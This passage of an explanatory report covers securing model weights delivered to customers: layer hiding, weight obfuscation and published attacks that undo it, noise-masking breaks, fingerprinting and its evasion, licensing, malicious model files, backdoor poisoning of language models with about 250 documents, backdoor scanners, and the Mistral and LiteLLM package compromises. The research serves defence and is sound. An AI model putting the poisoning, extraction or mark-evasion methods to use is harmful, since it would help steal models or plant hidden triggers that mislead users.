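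| Part of Llama2-70B that the vendor hid | Copy's average score, as a share of the original's |
|---|---|
| The last layer | 77.9 per cent |
| The first two layers | 21.9 per cent |
| All layers | 22.8 per cent |

When the vendor hides every layer, the attacker can only query the model, so 22.8 per cent serves as q. Hiding only the last layer gives g = (77.9 − 22.8) / (100 − 22.8), or about 0.71. Hiding the first two layers gives a g of about zero. Those two layers contain 2.5 per cent of the model's parameters according to the paper's results table, but 1.25 per cent according to its text.

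Protecting only the last layer fails because the thief already has 79 of the 80 layers and has to learn only the final step. If the first layers are protected instead, small errors in the thief's replacements carry through every later layer. Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised model of infinite depth. If the replaced layer comes before a certain point, the output collapses to rank one, so the model's internal descriptions of different words become multiples of one another and lose most of what distinguished them. In Llama2-7B, protection weakened from about the fourteenth layer onwards.

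Extra training data barely helped the thief against the researchers' method. With 500,000 examples instead of 51,000, the score of the copied Llama2-7B rose only from 25.3 to 25.8 per cent of the original's. When only the last layer was secret, the same increase in data raised it from 86.5 to 96.9 per cent. Even 25 per cent overstates what the copy can do. On Llama2-70B, the copy scored almost nothing in programming and mathematics, and most of its points came from multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns some marks.

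Hiding layers makes a model harder for customers to fine-tune, because they cannot train the hidden layers. Increasing the number of hidden layers in Llama2-7B from one to five reduced its accuracy after training in mathematics from 29 to 21 per cent. The extra four layers gave the vendor little more protection, since hiding the first had already reduced the copy's score from 85 to 22 per cent of the original's. With the number of hidden layers set by the method, customised models came within 4 per cent of models whose layers could all be trained.

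These results may be too optimistic for phones. The method for choosing layers did not work on OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, where hiding the middle layers gave the best protection. The simulated thief also started with random numbers in the hidden layers. If the vendor built its model from a public one, as Mistral built Miqu from Llama 2, a thief would probably do better by starting with the public model's layers.

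### Disguising the weights outside the secure area

A device can also load weights that are useless on their own onto its fast chip and keep the information needed to correct them in the secure area.

*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) protects a model by splitting each table of weights W into a simple part L, which captures the largest patterns, and a remainder W − L. It leaves the remainder on the device and moves L into an adapter, a small add-on that suits the model to a task. It encrypts the adapter by keeping part of it as a key in the secure area. Without the key, GPT-2 repeated "a" endlessly, and the image generator Stable Diffusion produced shapeless pictures. An authorised user got almost exactly the original output, with less than 1 per cent extra computing. The researchers measured the delay on a phone by running only the middle part of the image model, because the whole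 model did not fit in memory.

Retraining weakened the protection considerably. The original model scored 0.267 on how well its pictures matched their captions, and the disguised one scored 0.118. Training on 100,000 samples raised the disguised model's score to 0.231, about three-quarters of the way back, though Ahn and colleagues describe this as far below the original. Undoing the protection still took much more work than with NNSplitter, an older method whose protected model recovered fully after 1,000 samples. Ahn and colleagues claim practical resistance, not cryptographic security, and exclude side channels and leaks of the key.

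*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) describes a scheme for image-recognition networks that splits the network's filters into pieces, mixes in decoys and shuffles them. The fast chip processes both the real pieces and the decoys, and the secure area combines only the results from the real pieces, in the right order. The preprint's abstract claims 16 per cent less overhead than comparable schemes, but a note beside the number shows that the real value still has to be filled in, so the claim should be disregarded for now.

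The broadest test of such disguises is by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. They showed that seven published schemes change the weights in only four ways, which can all fit into one formula:

(W + S + L) D Π.

S changes a few scattered numbers, L adds a simple pattern, D multiplies each column by a secret number, and Π shuffles the columns. None of these does much to hide a column's direction, which is the proportions between its numbers.

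Suppose a public model has the columns (3, 4) and (5, 0), and the vendor's fine-tuning changes them to (3.1, 4) and (5, 0.2). The vendor then multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 10, and swaps them. The thief sees (50, 2) and (6.2, 8). The first points in almost the same direction as (5, 0) and the second in almost the same direction as (3, 4), so the thief can undo the swap. The thief can then compare lengths to estimate that the vendor multiplied these columns by about 10 and 2.

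Zhou and colleagues' attack also removes the added pattern by comparing several disguised versions of the same weights, then corrects the remaining errors with a little training. They tried it on language and image models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The copies it made of models disguised with five published schemes averaged about 90.5 per cent accuracy. An attacker with the undisguised weights reached 91.1 per cent, and one who trained the public model on the same small set of examples reached 62.5 per cent, so g is about 0.98. An attacker who could make many more queries might do better than 62.5 per cent without the weights, and so gain less from having them.

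The researchers also proposed a new disguise that blends rows and columns together, so no original column remains. Copies then averaged 62.2 per cent, no better than copies made without the weights. But the researchers did not adapt their attack to the new disguise. Several of the schemes they broke had also withstood the attacks their designers tried.

### Masking data with noise

Many of these schemes also mask the numbers passing through the model. The secure area adds random noise r to an input x and sends the sum to the fast chip, which multiplies it by the weights W. The secure area then subtracts Wr, which it has computed in advance:

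W(x + r) − Wr = Wx.

Let W have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and let x = (4, 5) and r = (7, −2). The fast chip receives x + r = (11, 3) and returns W(x + r) = (25, 20). The secure area subtracts Wr = (12, 1) and gets (13, 19), which is Wx.

The noise hides x but not W, which the fast chip needs for the multiplication. Schemes such as TransLinkGuard therefore also shuffle the weights, and the secure area shuffles each input to match. The noise stops an observer from working out the shuffle order. If the noise r is new and completely random each time, masking x with it is a one-time pad, a cipher that reveals nothing about x.

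If the device uses the same noise vector r twice, an observer can subtract one masked input from the other and get the difference between the real inputs. An attacker who can submit an input of all zeros gets r itself. Developers try to avoid this by storing a few noise vectors and mixing them in new random proportions each time, but the mixtures still follow a pattern. Suppose the stored vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Any mixture has the form (a, b, a + b), so its first number plus its second minus its third is always zero. An attacker who does the same calculation on a masked input cancels the noise and gets x₁ + x₂ − x₃ for the real input.

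A real model gives the attacker many more such sums. In the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model, the masked vectors have 14,336 numbers, so ten stored noise vectors leave 14,326 independent combinations free of noise. Saini and colleagues used these combinations to find the shuffle by submitting inputs with a single 1 and seeing where it ended up. They recovered one layer's secrets in about 6 minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. They attacked a simulation of the scheme and assumed that the secure area itself worked perfectly.

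Saini and colleagues also broke the check that two systems, Soter and TSQP, use to detect tampering. Both systems mix test inputs, whose correct answers they already know, into the data they send to the fast chip. Because the tests come from a small stored set, an attacker can recognise them, answer them correctly and falsify all the other results. In a vehicle, intruders who controlled the operating system could change the model's output this way without setting off the check.

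New noise for every input would prevent both attacks, but the secure area would then have to calculate Wr each time, which is the work the design is meant to avoid. On a server processor, this raised the wait for the first token from 3.61 to 187 seconds. A device could instead prepare noise while idle and use it only once, but by the same measurements, enough noise for 1,000 tokens would take about 37 minutes to prepare and 2.4 gigabytes to store.

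### What each design costs

| Design | What a thief gains over querying | Speed and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model in the secure area (Wang and colleagues) | Nothing if the area holds; possibly everything by tapping the memory | First token 5 to 28 per cent later; about 8 gigabytes of secure memory for an 8-billion-parameter model |
| Last layer hidden (Huang and colleagues) | g of about 0.71 on Llama2-70B | About 1 per cent of the weights in the secure area |
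| First layers hidden (Huang and colleagues) | Almost nothing in tests that started from random layers | About 2.5 to 6 per cent of the weights in the secure area |
| Strongest patterns removed (Ahn and colleagues) | A damaged model that retraining largely repairs | Under 1 per cent extra computing |
| Weights shuffled, scaled or lightly altered (Zhou and colleagues) | g of about 0.98 | Little secure memory; slow transfers |
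| Shuffled weights with reused noise (Saini and colleagues) | The exact weights | 3.61 seconds to the first token; about 0.7 megabytes per layer |
| Shuffled weights with new noise (Saini and colleagues) | Nothing from this attack | 187 seconds to the first token; about 224 megabytes for one layer's weights |

The speeds come from different machines and models, so they are only a rough guide. Moving data and restoring the results also offset some of the time saved by using the fast chip. In Zhou and colleagues' prototype, one block of a small language model took 903 milliseconds with the new disguise. Those two steps took most of that time, and the fast chip accounted for only 5 milliseconds. The prototype ran in Python, so a commercial version should be faster.

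For a phone with enough memory, the whole-model design looks best against malicious apps and owners who attack only through software. It is much less convincing for a device that a skilled enemy may capture. If a military drone that recognises objects with an on-board model crashes in hostile territory, its finders can open it, tap its memory and record its signals for as long as they like, and they may have several identical drones to practise on. The designs by Wang et al., Ahn et al. and Zhou et al. all leave side-channel attacks out of scope, and a drone without a radio link cannot receive an order to erase itself.

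The drone's makers could have the crew load the decryption key before each flight and keep it only in memory that loses its contents without power. Anyone who found the drone with a dead battery would get only an encrypted file. If the drone still had power, they might get the model. A car maker has less use for this method, because its customers expect to start the car themselves. It can keep some of its models on its own servers, but the one that decides when to brake has to be in the car.

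## Tracing copies and limiting them by contract

If someone extracts the bank's model from a phone or a server, the vendor will want to know which customer's copy it was. Mistral's chief executive said that the leaked Miqu file was watermarked, but he did not say whether the watermark had identified the customer. A watermark that does so gives the vendor evidence, which is most useful against a customer that has signed a contract.

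### Four kinds of mark

Researchers name these marks inconsistently. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one paper calls a technique "instructional fingerprinting" and another calls the same kind of technique "backdoor watermarking". It is clearer to describe a mark by where it is and what a match would show.

An output watermark is a pattern in the text a model produces. For example, the software that chooses each word might favour words from a secret list containing half the vocabulary. An ordinary 200-word text would have about 100 words from the list. If the words were independent, the chance of it having 130 or more would be less than 1 in 50,000. A text with that many probably came from the vendor's model, but anyone with an account could have produced it. A self-hosting customer also controls the software that chooses the words and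 can leave the watermark out, unless the vendor has trained the model itself to produce the pattern.

A vendor can mark a model's weights, usually by training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. The vendor can then check whether a suspect model is a copy by asking it that question over a network, without seeing its files.

A behavioural fingerprint requires no change to the model, so a vendor can use it on copies delivered years ago. The vendor compares the suspect model's behaviour with that of its own model. This comparison measures similarity, which Liu and colleagues regard as statistical evidence and not proof. It also cannot show which of two customers a copy came from if both received identical files.

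A vendor has to put a different mark in each copy to trace a leaked one to a customer. A match identifies the copy but not who took it, who could have been the customer, one of its employees or an intruder.

| Mark | What the vendor needs for the test | What a match supports | Whom it may convince |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output watermark | Some text and the secret key | The text came from this model | Anyone who trusts the key and the detector |
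| Mark in the weights | Answers from the suspect model | The suspect descends from the marked model | A court or auditor, if the vendor recorded the mark before delivery |
| Behavioural fingerprint | Answers from the suspect and from other models | The suspect resembles the vendor's model | An investigator deciding whether to look further |
| Customer mark | Answers from the suspect and a record of who received which mark | The suspect descends from one customer's copy | The customer, or a court, alongside other evidence |

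Proving a match to outsiders reveals the secret questions used to identify the copy, and a hostile host that learns them can block them. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, advise owners to assume that each question becomes useless after one test. A copy with 1,000 secret questions would then allow 50 tests of 20 questions each.

### How a vendor plants and tests a fingerprint

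Chain & Hash is a method from Microsoft that Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, designed to make false claims of ownership difficult. The vendor writes ten secret questions, Q, and a list of 256 possible answers, R, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". It then calculates the answer to each question qᵢ:

answer number = H(qᵢ, Q, R) mod 256.

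H is a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length number that nobody can predict without calculating it. Because the calculation includes all ten questions, changing one of them changes every answer. The vendor therefore cannot look at a rival's model and choose answers to match it.

The vendor trains the model on these pairs, surrounding the questions with random text and many different system prompts so that a thief's instructions are less likely to disrupt the answers. It also includes ordinary questions with the model's original answers, to keep the model's general behaviour the same. Training stops when the model has at least a 90 per cent probability of giving each secret answer. To test a suspect model, the vendor asks it the ten questions and claims ownership if at least two replies begin with the right answer.

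Russinovich and colleagues tried this on models with up to 13 billion parameters. Marking a copy took between about 8 minutes and 10 hours on eight graphics processors. At 10 hours each, marking copies for 50 customers one after another would take about three weeks.

Unmarked models gave a particular secret answer less than once in 1,000 attempts. At that rate, an unrelated model would pass the test about 45 times in a million. That chance is low for a single test, but a dishonest vendor could keep inventing sets of questions until somebody else's model passed. The vendor would need about 22,000 sets on average, or 220,000 questions, which is feasible for anyone with the weights. Russinovich and colleagues propose to settle rival claims by testing the earliest public version of the model. A privately licensed model has no public version, so its vendor should deposit the questions with a third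 party before delivery.

### Which changes remove a mark

*The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods for tracing copies, tested on models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. One of them, PROSE, which the researchers invented, trains a model to follow private patterns of sentence structure when it writes conclusions on one subject, such as mathematics. The vendor asks a suspected copy 100 ordinary questions on that subject and claims the model if more than 22 answers follow the patterns.

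All six marks survived quantisation to 8 bits. The table gives the number of harder tests in which each method still identified the model.

| Method | Quantisation to 4 bits (3 models) | Fine-tuning (4 datasets) | Distillation that included mathematics (6 mixtures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain & Hash (ten secret questions) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Instructional Fingerprinting (eight secret questions) | 2 | 3 | 0 |
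| Scalable Fingerprinting (1,024 secret questions) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CTCC (a trigger spread over several turns of conversation) | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Semantically Conditioned Watermarking (a word pattern in answers about mathematics) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| PROSE (sentence structures in answers about mathematics) | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Distillation removes most marks because the imitator never asks the secret questions, so the secret answers never enter the new model's training data. PROSE's pattern appears in ordinary answers, so distillation can copy it. When only 50 of the imitator's 1,000 training examples were about mathematics, 57 of the new model's 100 test answers followed the pattern. With no mathematics in the training data, the test failed.

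The other methods did better in their own developers' tests. Chain & Hash failed in Sun and colleagues' test after fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset. Russinovich and colleagues could still use it to identify models fine-tuned on Alpaca, though one combination of settings needed up to 270 attempts. In Nasery and colleagues' test, more than 60 per cent of 8,192 marks survived training on the same dataset. The tests used different models and different rules for counting a success, which explains part of the gap. Researchers may also put more effort into setting up their own method than their rivals'. Nobody has independently repeated the PROSE results.

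Vendors can be fairly confident that a model's marks will survive quantisation. *FPEdit* (2025) reports that nearly all of its marks survived at both 8 and 4 bits. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that most of its marked models also kept their marks through fine-tuning on general and medical data.

There is less evidence on merging, in which someone combines the weights of two models. *CTCC* (2025) claims to resist merging better than earlier methods. In *FPEdit*'s tests, a method called UTF kept all its marks no matter how much of an unmarked model the researchers mixed in. UTF builds its questions from tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training data. The unmarked model hardly uses the corresponding weights, so mixing it in does little to overwrite the mark.

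A host worried about distillation can instead mark its outputs, hoping that an imitator's model will pick up the pattern. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) presents marks designed for this purpose. But in *δ-Steal* (2025), Dang, Lai and colleagues trained imitations on watermarked answers and evaded detection in up to 97 per cent of cases.

### The chance of a false accusation

Suppose the vendor puts 20 secret questions to a suspect model, and an unrelated model has a 1 per cent chance of matching each answer by accident. If the vendor makes an accusation after at least five matches, the chance of accusing somebody falsely is

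P = Σ C(20, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 5 to 20,

or about 1.4 in a million. C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions match.

With 1,000 customers, the vendor has 1,000 different sets of marks to check for in the suspect model. The chance that at least one set matches by accident is 1 − (1 − P)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.14 per cent. If the vendor also checks 1,000 unrelated models found online, it runs a million tests and should expect between one and two false matches. Requiring six matches instead of five would reduce the chance of any false match in those million tests from about 75 per cent to about 3 per cent.

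A stricter threshold also misses more real copies. If fine-tuning has damaged the marks so that each question works only 30 per cent of the time, the vendor would identify a stolen copy 76 per cent of the time with a threshold of five and 58 per cent of the time with a threshold of six.

All these figures assume that accidental matches are independent, an assumption that can easily fail. Suppose the 20 questions are four groups of five near-copies, and a model that matches one question in a group matches all five. Each question still has a 1 per cent chance of an accidental match, but the chance of at least five matches is now 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9 per cent, which is nearly 30,000 times the original figure. A vendor should therefore write varied questions and try them on many unrelated models before relying on the formula.

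The 0.14 per cent figure is also not the chance that an accused customer is innocent, because a correct match may lead to a customer, such as a bank, whose copy an intruder stole. *AttnDiff* (2026) warns that wrong attributions could lead to unwarranted legal accusations, and recommends human review alongside the technical test.

### Customers who compare copies

Two customers with differently marked copies can run both and compare the answers. If the copies disagree about a question, it may be one of the secret questions, and the customers can refuse to answer it. When every mark is unique to one customer, this can hide all the marks.

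Nasery and colleagues get around this by giving each mark to a random selection of customers. One of their simulations had 2,048 copies and 2,048 marks. Each copy had a 24.3 per cent chance of receiving any particular mark, so it would carry about 500. Three customers who compared copies would find no disagreement on the roughly 29 marks they all shared (2,048 × 0.243³). An innocent customer would have about seven of those 29, so the three would stand out. The method almost always identified at least one member of such a group, provided the group answered whenever its copies agreed.

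Larger groups are harder to catch. In the researchers' proof, the number of marks that guarantees catching a group of K customers grows roughly in proportion to 2ᴷKᴷ⁺¹, so going from three customers to four multiplies it by about 25. The researchers doubt that large groups will form, because running four copies for each request costs four times as much as running one. Chain & Hash proposes a simpler arrangement in which every pair of copies shares two questions, which takes 2,450 questions for 50 customers. This arrangement may fail against three customers who refuse to answer whenever any of their copies disagree.

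Customers can avoid the running costs by averaging their copies into one model. *BlackCATT* (2026) found that in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model, simple marks did not survive averaging, but its own marks, which were trained to withstand it, mostly did. An older scheme, DeepMarks, used codes designed to resist groups of customers who combine their copies, but *ZK-Trace* (2026) notes that DeepMarks assumes the owner can read the codes perfectly and sets no limit on false accusations that holds for groups of every size. A vendor would need such a limit before taking a customer to court.

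A single customer may be able to defeat the marks without partners. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, acted as a hostile host and defeated at least 94 per cent of the secret questions in nine of ten schemes, and 65 per cent in the tenth, while keeping the model useful. Marks are therefore better for tracing careless leaks than for catching a competitor that expects the test. They do not help if the thief runs the copy privately and the vendor can never test it.

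### What a licence can demand

A contract can forbid copying that no technical measure would detect, but it binds only those who sign it. Published licences for downloadable models offer weak protection because the vendor usually does not know who has the files. Meta's Llama 3.3 licence (2024) requires recipients to stop using the model and delete it when the agreement ends, but gives Meta no right to inspect anyone's machines. It also requires companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask for separate permission. Google's terms for Gemma 3 (2025) also require deletion and reserve a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but Google cannot remotely restrict a copy that has no connection to it.

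Contracts for ordinary business software offer a better precedent for inspections. Oracle's standard terms let it audit a customer's use of its programs on 45 days' written notice. That works for finding unlicensed software, which is hard to remove from a working business in that time. But a customer could hide a stolen copy of an AI model in an afternoon, so the vendor needs to inspect at short notice, possibly through an independent auditor whom both sides trust.

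A sensible licence for the bank would name the servers and the permitted uses, limit the number of administrators, and require the bank to report a suspected leak within a day. It would also cover customised versions, since a model the bank has fine-tuned still contains most of the vendor's work. Several of these duties are hard to check at an air-gapped site.

| Duty | What an auditor can check at an air-gapped site | What the vendor has to take on trust |
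|---|---|---|
| Keep the model at named sites | The listed servers and their serial numbers | That no other machine holds a copy |
| Use it only for agreed purposes | Logs, if the customer keeps them and shows them | That the logs are complete |
| Restrict staff access | Account lists and door records | What an authorised administrator did with the files |
| Report incidents promptly | The reporting procedure and past reports | That the customer reported every incident |
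| Delete the model at the end | The destruction of listed drives | That there are no other copies or backups |
| Pay for a leak | Insurance and accounts | That it will be possible to prove who caused the leak |

The logs may contain the requests that the bank wanted to keep confidential by hosting the model itself. An auditor could avoid reading them by checking only the number and timing of requests, which might reveal large-scale distillation but not most forbidden uses. Remote shut-off and expiring licences can help enforce the duty to stop using the model, within the limits described earlier.

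The liability clause is often the weakest, because software contracts commonly cap damages at about a year's fees. If a customer pays $2 million a year and leaks a model that cost $100 million to train, the cap covers 2 per cent of that cost. A higher cap for breaches of confidentiality would help, but only if the customer can pay, and damages cannot recover the leaked file.

### Choosing the model and the customer

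Since a licence cannot undo a leak, the vendor's most important decision is which model to deliver, and it must make that decision before signing. It can deliver an older or smaller model whose loss it could tolerate, as Mistral could tolerate the loss of Miqu. It can also deliver a specialised model. A small model trained only to write banking software gives a thief much less than a large general model fine-tuned for the same job, because fine-tuning leaves most of the large model's other abilities in the weights.

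A vendor vetting a customer can check who owns the company, which governments have power over it, how it has handled other suppliers' secrets, and who would administer the servers. These checks do less to reduce the risk from staff, such as the employee who leaked Miqu, than the risk from the organisation itself.

A vendor can roughly estimate how much revenue a customer must bring in to justify the risk of a leak. Suppose each customer has an independent 1 per cent yearly chance of leaking the model, and the first leak would cost the vendor $200 million. The first customer adds an expected loss of $2 million a year. The fiftieth adds only about $1.2 million, because there is already a 39 per cent chance that one of the other 49 will leak the model. A vendor that considers only its own losses therefore has less reason to be careful as it delivers the model to more customers. But a careless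 customer with a 20 per cent yearly chance of leaking it would add about $24 million, even as the fiftieth customer. These estimates exclude harm to the public, which the vendor may never have to pay for. If the model could give serious help with a weapon or a major cyberattack, that harm could outweigh any licence fee, and the vendor should keep the model on machines it controls.

### Safety frameworks and the EU code

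Several AI companies have published frameworks that tie a model's protection to its abilities. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels based on RAND's: Level 2 for models that could give substantial help with biological or cyber attacks, Level 3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and Level 4 for those that could automate it. A bank would have to meet the recommended level to hold such a model on equal terms, but doing so would not stop the bank itself from copying the model.

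Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to document how models that needed its ASL-3 security standard would meet it even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Anthropic has rewritten the policy since then, so this clause may not describe its present duties. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model with High capability. If the model will run on a customer's server, OpenAI could not count safeguards that the customer can switch off toward this requirement.

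The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more detailed. Its security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires signatories to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. A copy licensed privately to a bank is neither public nor deleted, so on a plain reading the duty continues after delivery.

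The code asks signatories to keep a register of every device and location where they store the weights, watch for copying to unmanaged devices, encrypt the files, and run the model in attested enclaves. They may substitute other measures that achieve the same aims. They must also screen employees and contractors who could access the weights. A vendor that delivers a model would need its licence to extend the register to the customer's servers and the screening to the customer's administrators. If someone steals the weights, the vendor must send the authorities a first report within five days of learning that the model was involved, which is another reason to require quick notice from customers.

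The code exempts a model from these security duties if a more capable model is openly downloadable. A vendor can therefore give customers an exempt model without meeting the duties, but the bank could download the better open model instead.

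## What the buyer has to check and maintain

A bank that downloads an open-weight model has to check that the files are genuine and harmless, and then keep the machines that run them secure. A host would otherwise do this work, though the bank has no vendor's secret to protect. A customer with licensed weights has the same two jobs but can ask the vendor for help.

### Model files that run code

A model file needs to contain only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, but some formats also allow executable instructions. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, traditionally saves weights with Python's pickle module, which records the steps for rebuilding an object in memory. Those steps can include calling a function by name, so an attacker can make a file that rebuilds a working model and also calls a function that runs system commands. The command runs as soon as someone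 loads the file, with all the permissions of the program that loaded it.

Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch by default accepts only plain data and a short list of approved functions when it loads a file. Users of older versions could switch on the same restriction, but a flaw disclosed in April 2025 (CVE-2025-32434) let a malicious file bypass it.

Safetensors, a file format from Hugging Face, has no place for instructions. The file begins with a header that gives each table's name, number type, dimensions and position, and the rest is raw numbers. The loader can check that the sizes in the header are consistent. For example, a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns at 2 bytes per number must occupy 33,554,432 bytes, so the loader rejects the file if the header assigns the table any other amount of space.

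The safetensors format protects the computer that loads the model, but an attacker can still change the model's weights. Model folders also sometimes include Python scripts, and a buyer who allows the loading software to run them loses most of the protection that safetensors provides.

### What hashes, signatures and component lists prove

Buyers can check a delivery with three kinds of record. A hash is a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. A digital signature shows that someone with a particular secret key signed the hash. A component list, often called a software bill of materials, names the programs and libraries in a product, and versions for AI products can also name the base model and training data.

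| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one from which somebody calculated the hash | Who calculated it, since an attacker who can replace the file may be able to replace the published hash too |
| Signature | Someone with the signing key approved exactly these files | Whether a thief had the key, and how the model behaves |
| Component list | What the supplier says the product contains | Whether the list is true and complete |

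Of these, a component list is the weakest proof, but it may save the most time. When researchers find a flaw in a library, a buyer with good lists can search them for the library's name instead of inspecting every server.

### Verifying one signed model

Suppose a hospital wants a model that summarises doctors' notes. The publisher supplies a folder with six files: four safetensors files of weights, a settings file and a vocabulary file. It also supplies a manifest M, which lists the name and hash hᵢ of each file Fᵢ, and a signature σ, which it made by signing M with its secret key. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing project uses this general design. The hospital accepts the model if

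Verify(K, M, σ) is true, and H(Fᵢ) = hᵢ for all six files,

where K is the publisher's public key and H is the hash function. The work goes as follows:

1. The hospital gets K from somewhere other than the download page, such as its contract or the publisher's own website. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the page could supply a false key along with the false files.
2. It checks σ against M. If this fails, it stops, because nobody can vouch for the list of hashes.
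3. It recalculates the hash of every file and compares it with M.
4. It looks for files that M does not mention. An added Python script would leave all six listed hashes unchanged.
5. It copies the approved files to an internal store, records their hashes, and has the servers check them again whenever they load the model.

The first step, verifying the software, is easy to neglect. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains how to verify a signed container image, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. It recommends fetching the public key from one unalterable version of LiteLLM's code. Fetching the key by release name is more convenient, but then the buyer relies on the rules that stop people from moving that name to a different version.

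If all five steps succeed, the hospital knows that the files came from someone with the publisher's key and have not changed since they were signed. The steps don't test what the model will do, so they would not catch a backdoor that the publisher unknowingly trained into it before signing.

### Backdoors in a genuine model

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without access to the publisher's systems, by putting documents where the publisher collects training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) tested how many documents this takes. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and their training data included documents designed to make them produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack worked reliably at every model size with 250 documents but did not work with 100.

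Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. If the attack had required a fixed share of the training data, an attacker would have needed about 5,500 documents for the largest model. A publisher therefore cannot assume that a huge training set reduces the risk.

It is less clear how far this result extends. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than stealing data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than frontier models. The experiment makes poisoning through public data more plausible, but it does not show that 250 documents could make a leading coding assistant commit sabotage.

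Buyers who hold the weights can search for backdoors in ways that customers of a hosted service cannot. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. The method relies on models memorising some of the examples used to poison them. It generates text from the model without a prompt, then searches the output for a trigger. In tests by Microsoft's own researchers on backdoors that produce a fixed response, it found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

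Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13. A clean result is more informative. If a buyer puts the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 100, and the scanner misses 5 in 41 backdoored models, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 1 in 800. But this estimate applies only to backdoors like those in the test.

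Some backdoors are much harder to expose. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first step of Microsoft's method on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive writing about Harry Potter rather than to a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 passages the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

Detectors have done very well on simpler targets. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes tests on 125 language models, about half of them with backdoors. One detector, BAIT, got a perfect score on its first attempt in a later round of the programme's tests. The triggers and responses in the models the programme supplied were random sentences of 5 to 20 words, so a detector could try to reconstruct a particular sentence. A detector would have no such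 sentence to find in a coding assistant that merely omits a security check in one customer's projects.

A model from an unfamiliar source is worth scanning, but the buyer should still limit the damage a bad model could do. For example, a hospital can let a model draft summaries but not change prescriptions, and a bank should check generated code before using it.

### The contamination of Mistral's packages

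The software around a model is easier to poison than the model itself. In May 2026, attackers poisoned the packages that programmers install to send requests to Mistral's models.

The attack began with TanStack, a collection of free tools for building user interfaces. Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Mistral AI and TanStack packages* (2026) relays the security firm Aikido's warning that malicious TanStack versions began appearing at around 19:20 UTC on 11 May. A worm, a program that spreads by itself, then led to malicious versions of other packages. The contaminated Mistral packages reached npm, the JavaScript registry, at 22:45 UTC, according to GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026).

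Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) describes an attack that involved one developer's device. Nine package versions on npm contained malicious code that could not run because it referred to a missing file. The malicious code in version 2.4.6 on PyPI, the Python registry, did work. When a program on a Linux machine imported that version, the code downloaded a second program that searched for credentials in the background. The registries removed the packages after about two to four hours. Mistral found no impact on its global infrastructure and closed the investigation on 14 May.

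A group called TeamPCP claimed much more. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the group offered to sell 450 of Mistral's code repositories, about 5 gigabytes, for $25,000 or less. It said the repositories contained code for training, fine-tuning and running models, and threatened to publish everything if nobody bought it within a week.

Mistral acknowledged in a statement that the criminals had compromised a code-management system, but said that the affected data was not part of its core repositories and that its hosted services, user data and research environments were safe. It did not confirm the number of repositories or their contents. The statement is hard to reconcile with the advisory, which mentions only a developer's device, unless Mistral does not count the code-management system as part of its global infrastructure.

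Several accounts blur this distinction. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, presents the theft of all 450 repositories as fact, as does TechRadar's summary. TechNadu's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* (2026) calls the claims unverified. A buyer urgently needs to find out whether any machine has installed version 2.4.6, but one that reads only the headlines might think it has to replace its Mistral model.

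Nobody has reported changes to Mistral's model weights. A hospital with a genuine Mistral model could still have had its passwords stolen if another program on the same server had imported the Python package.

### The LiteLLM compromise

Seven weeks earlier, on 24 March 2026, attackers had published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. LiteLLM is a program that lets an application reach many models through one interface. The malicious versions collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to an address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

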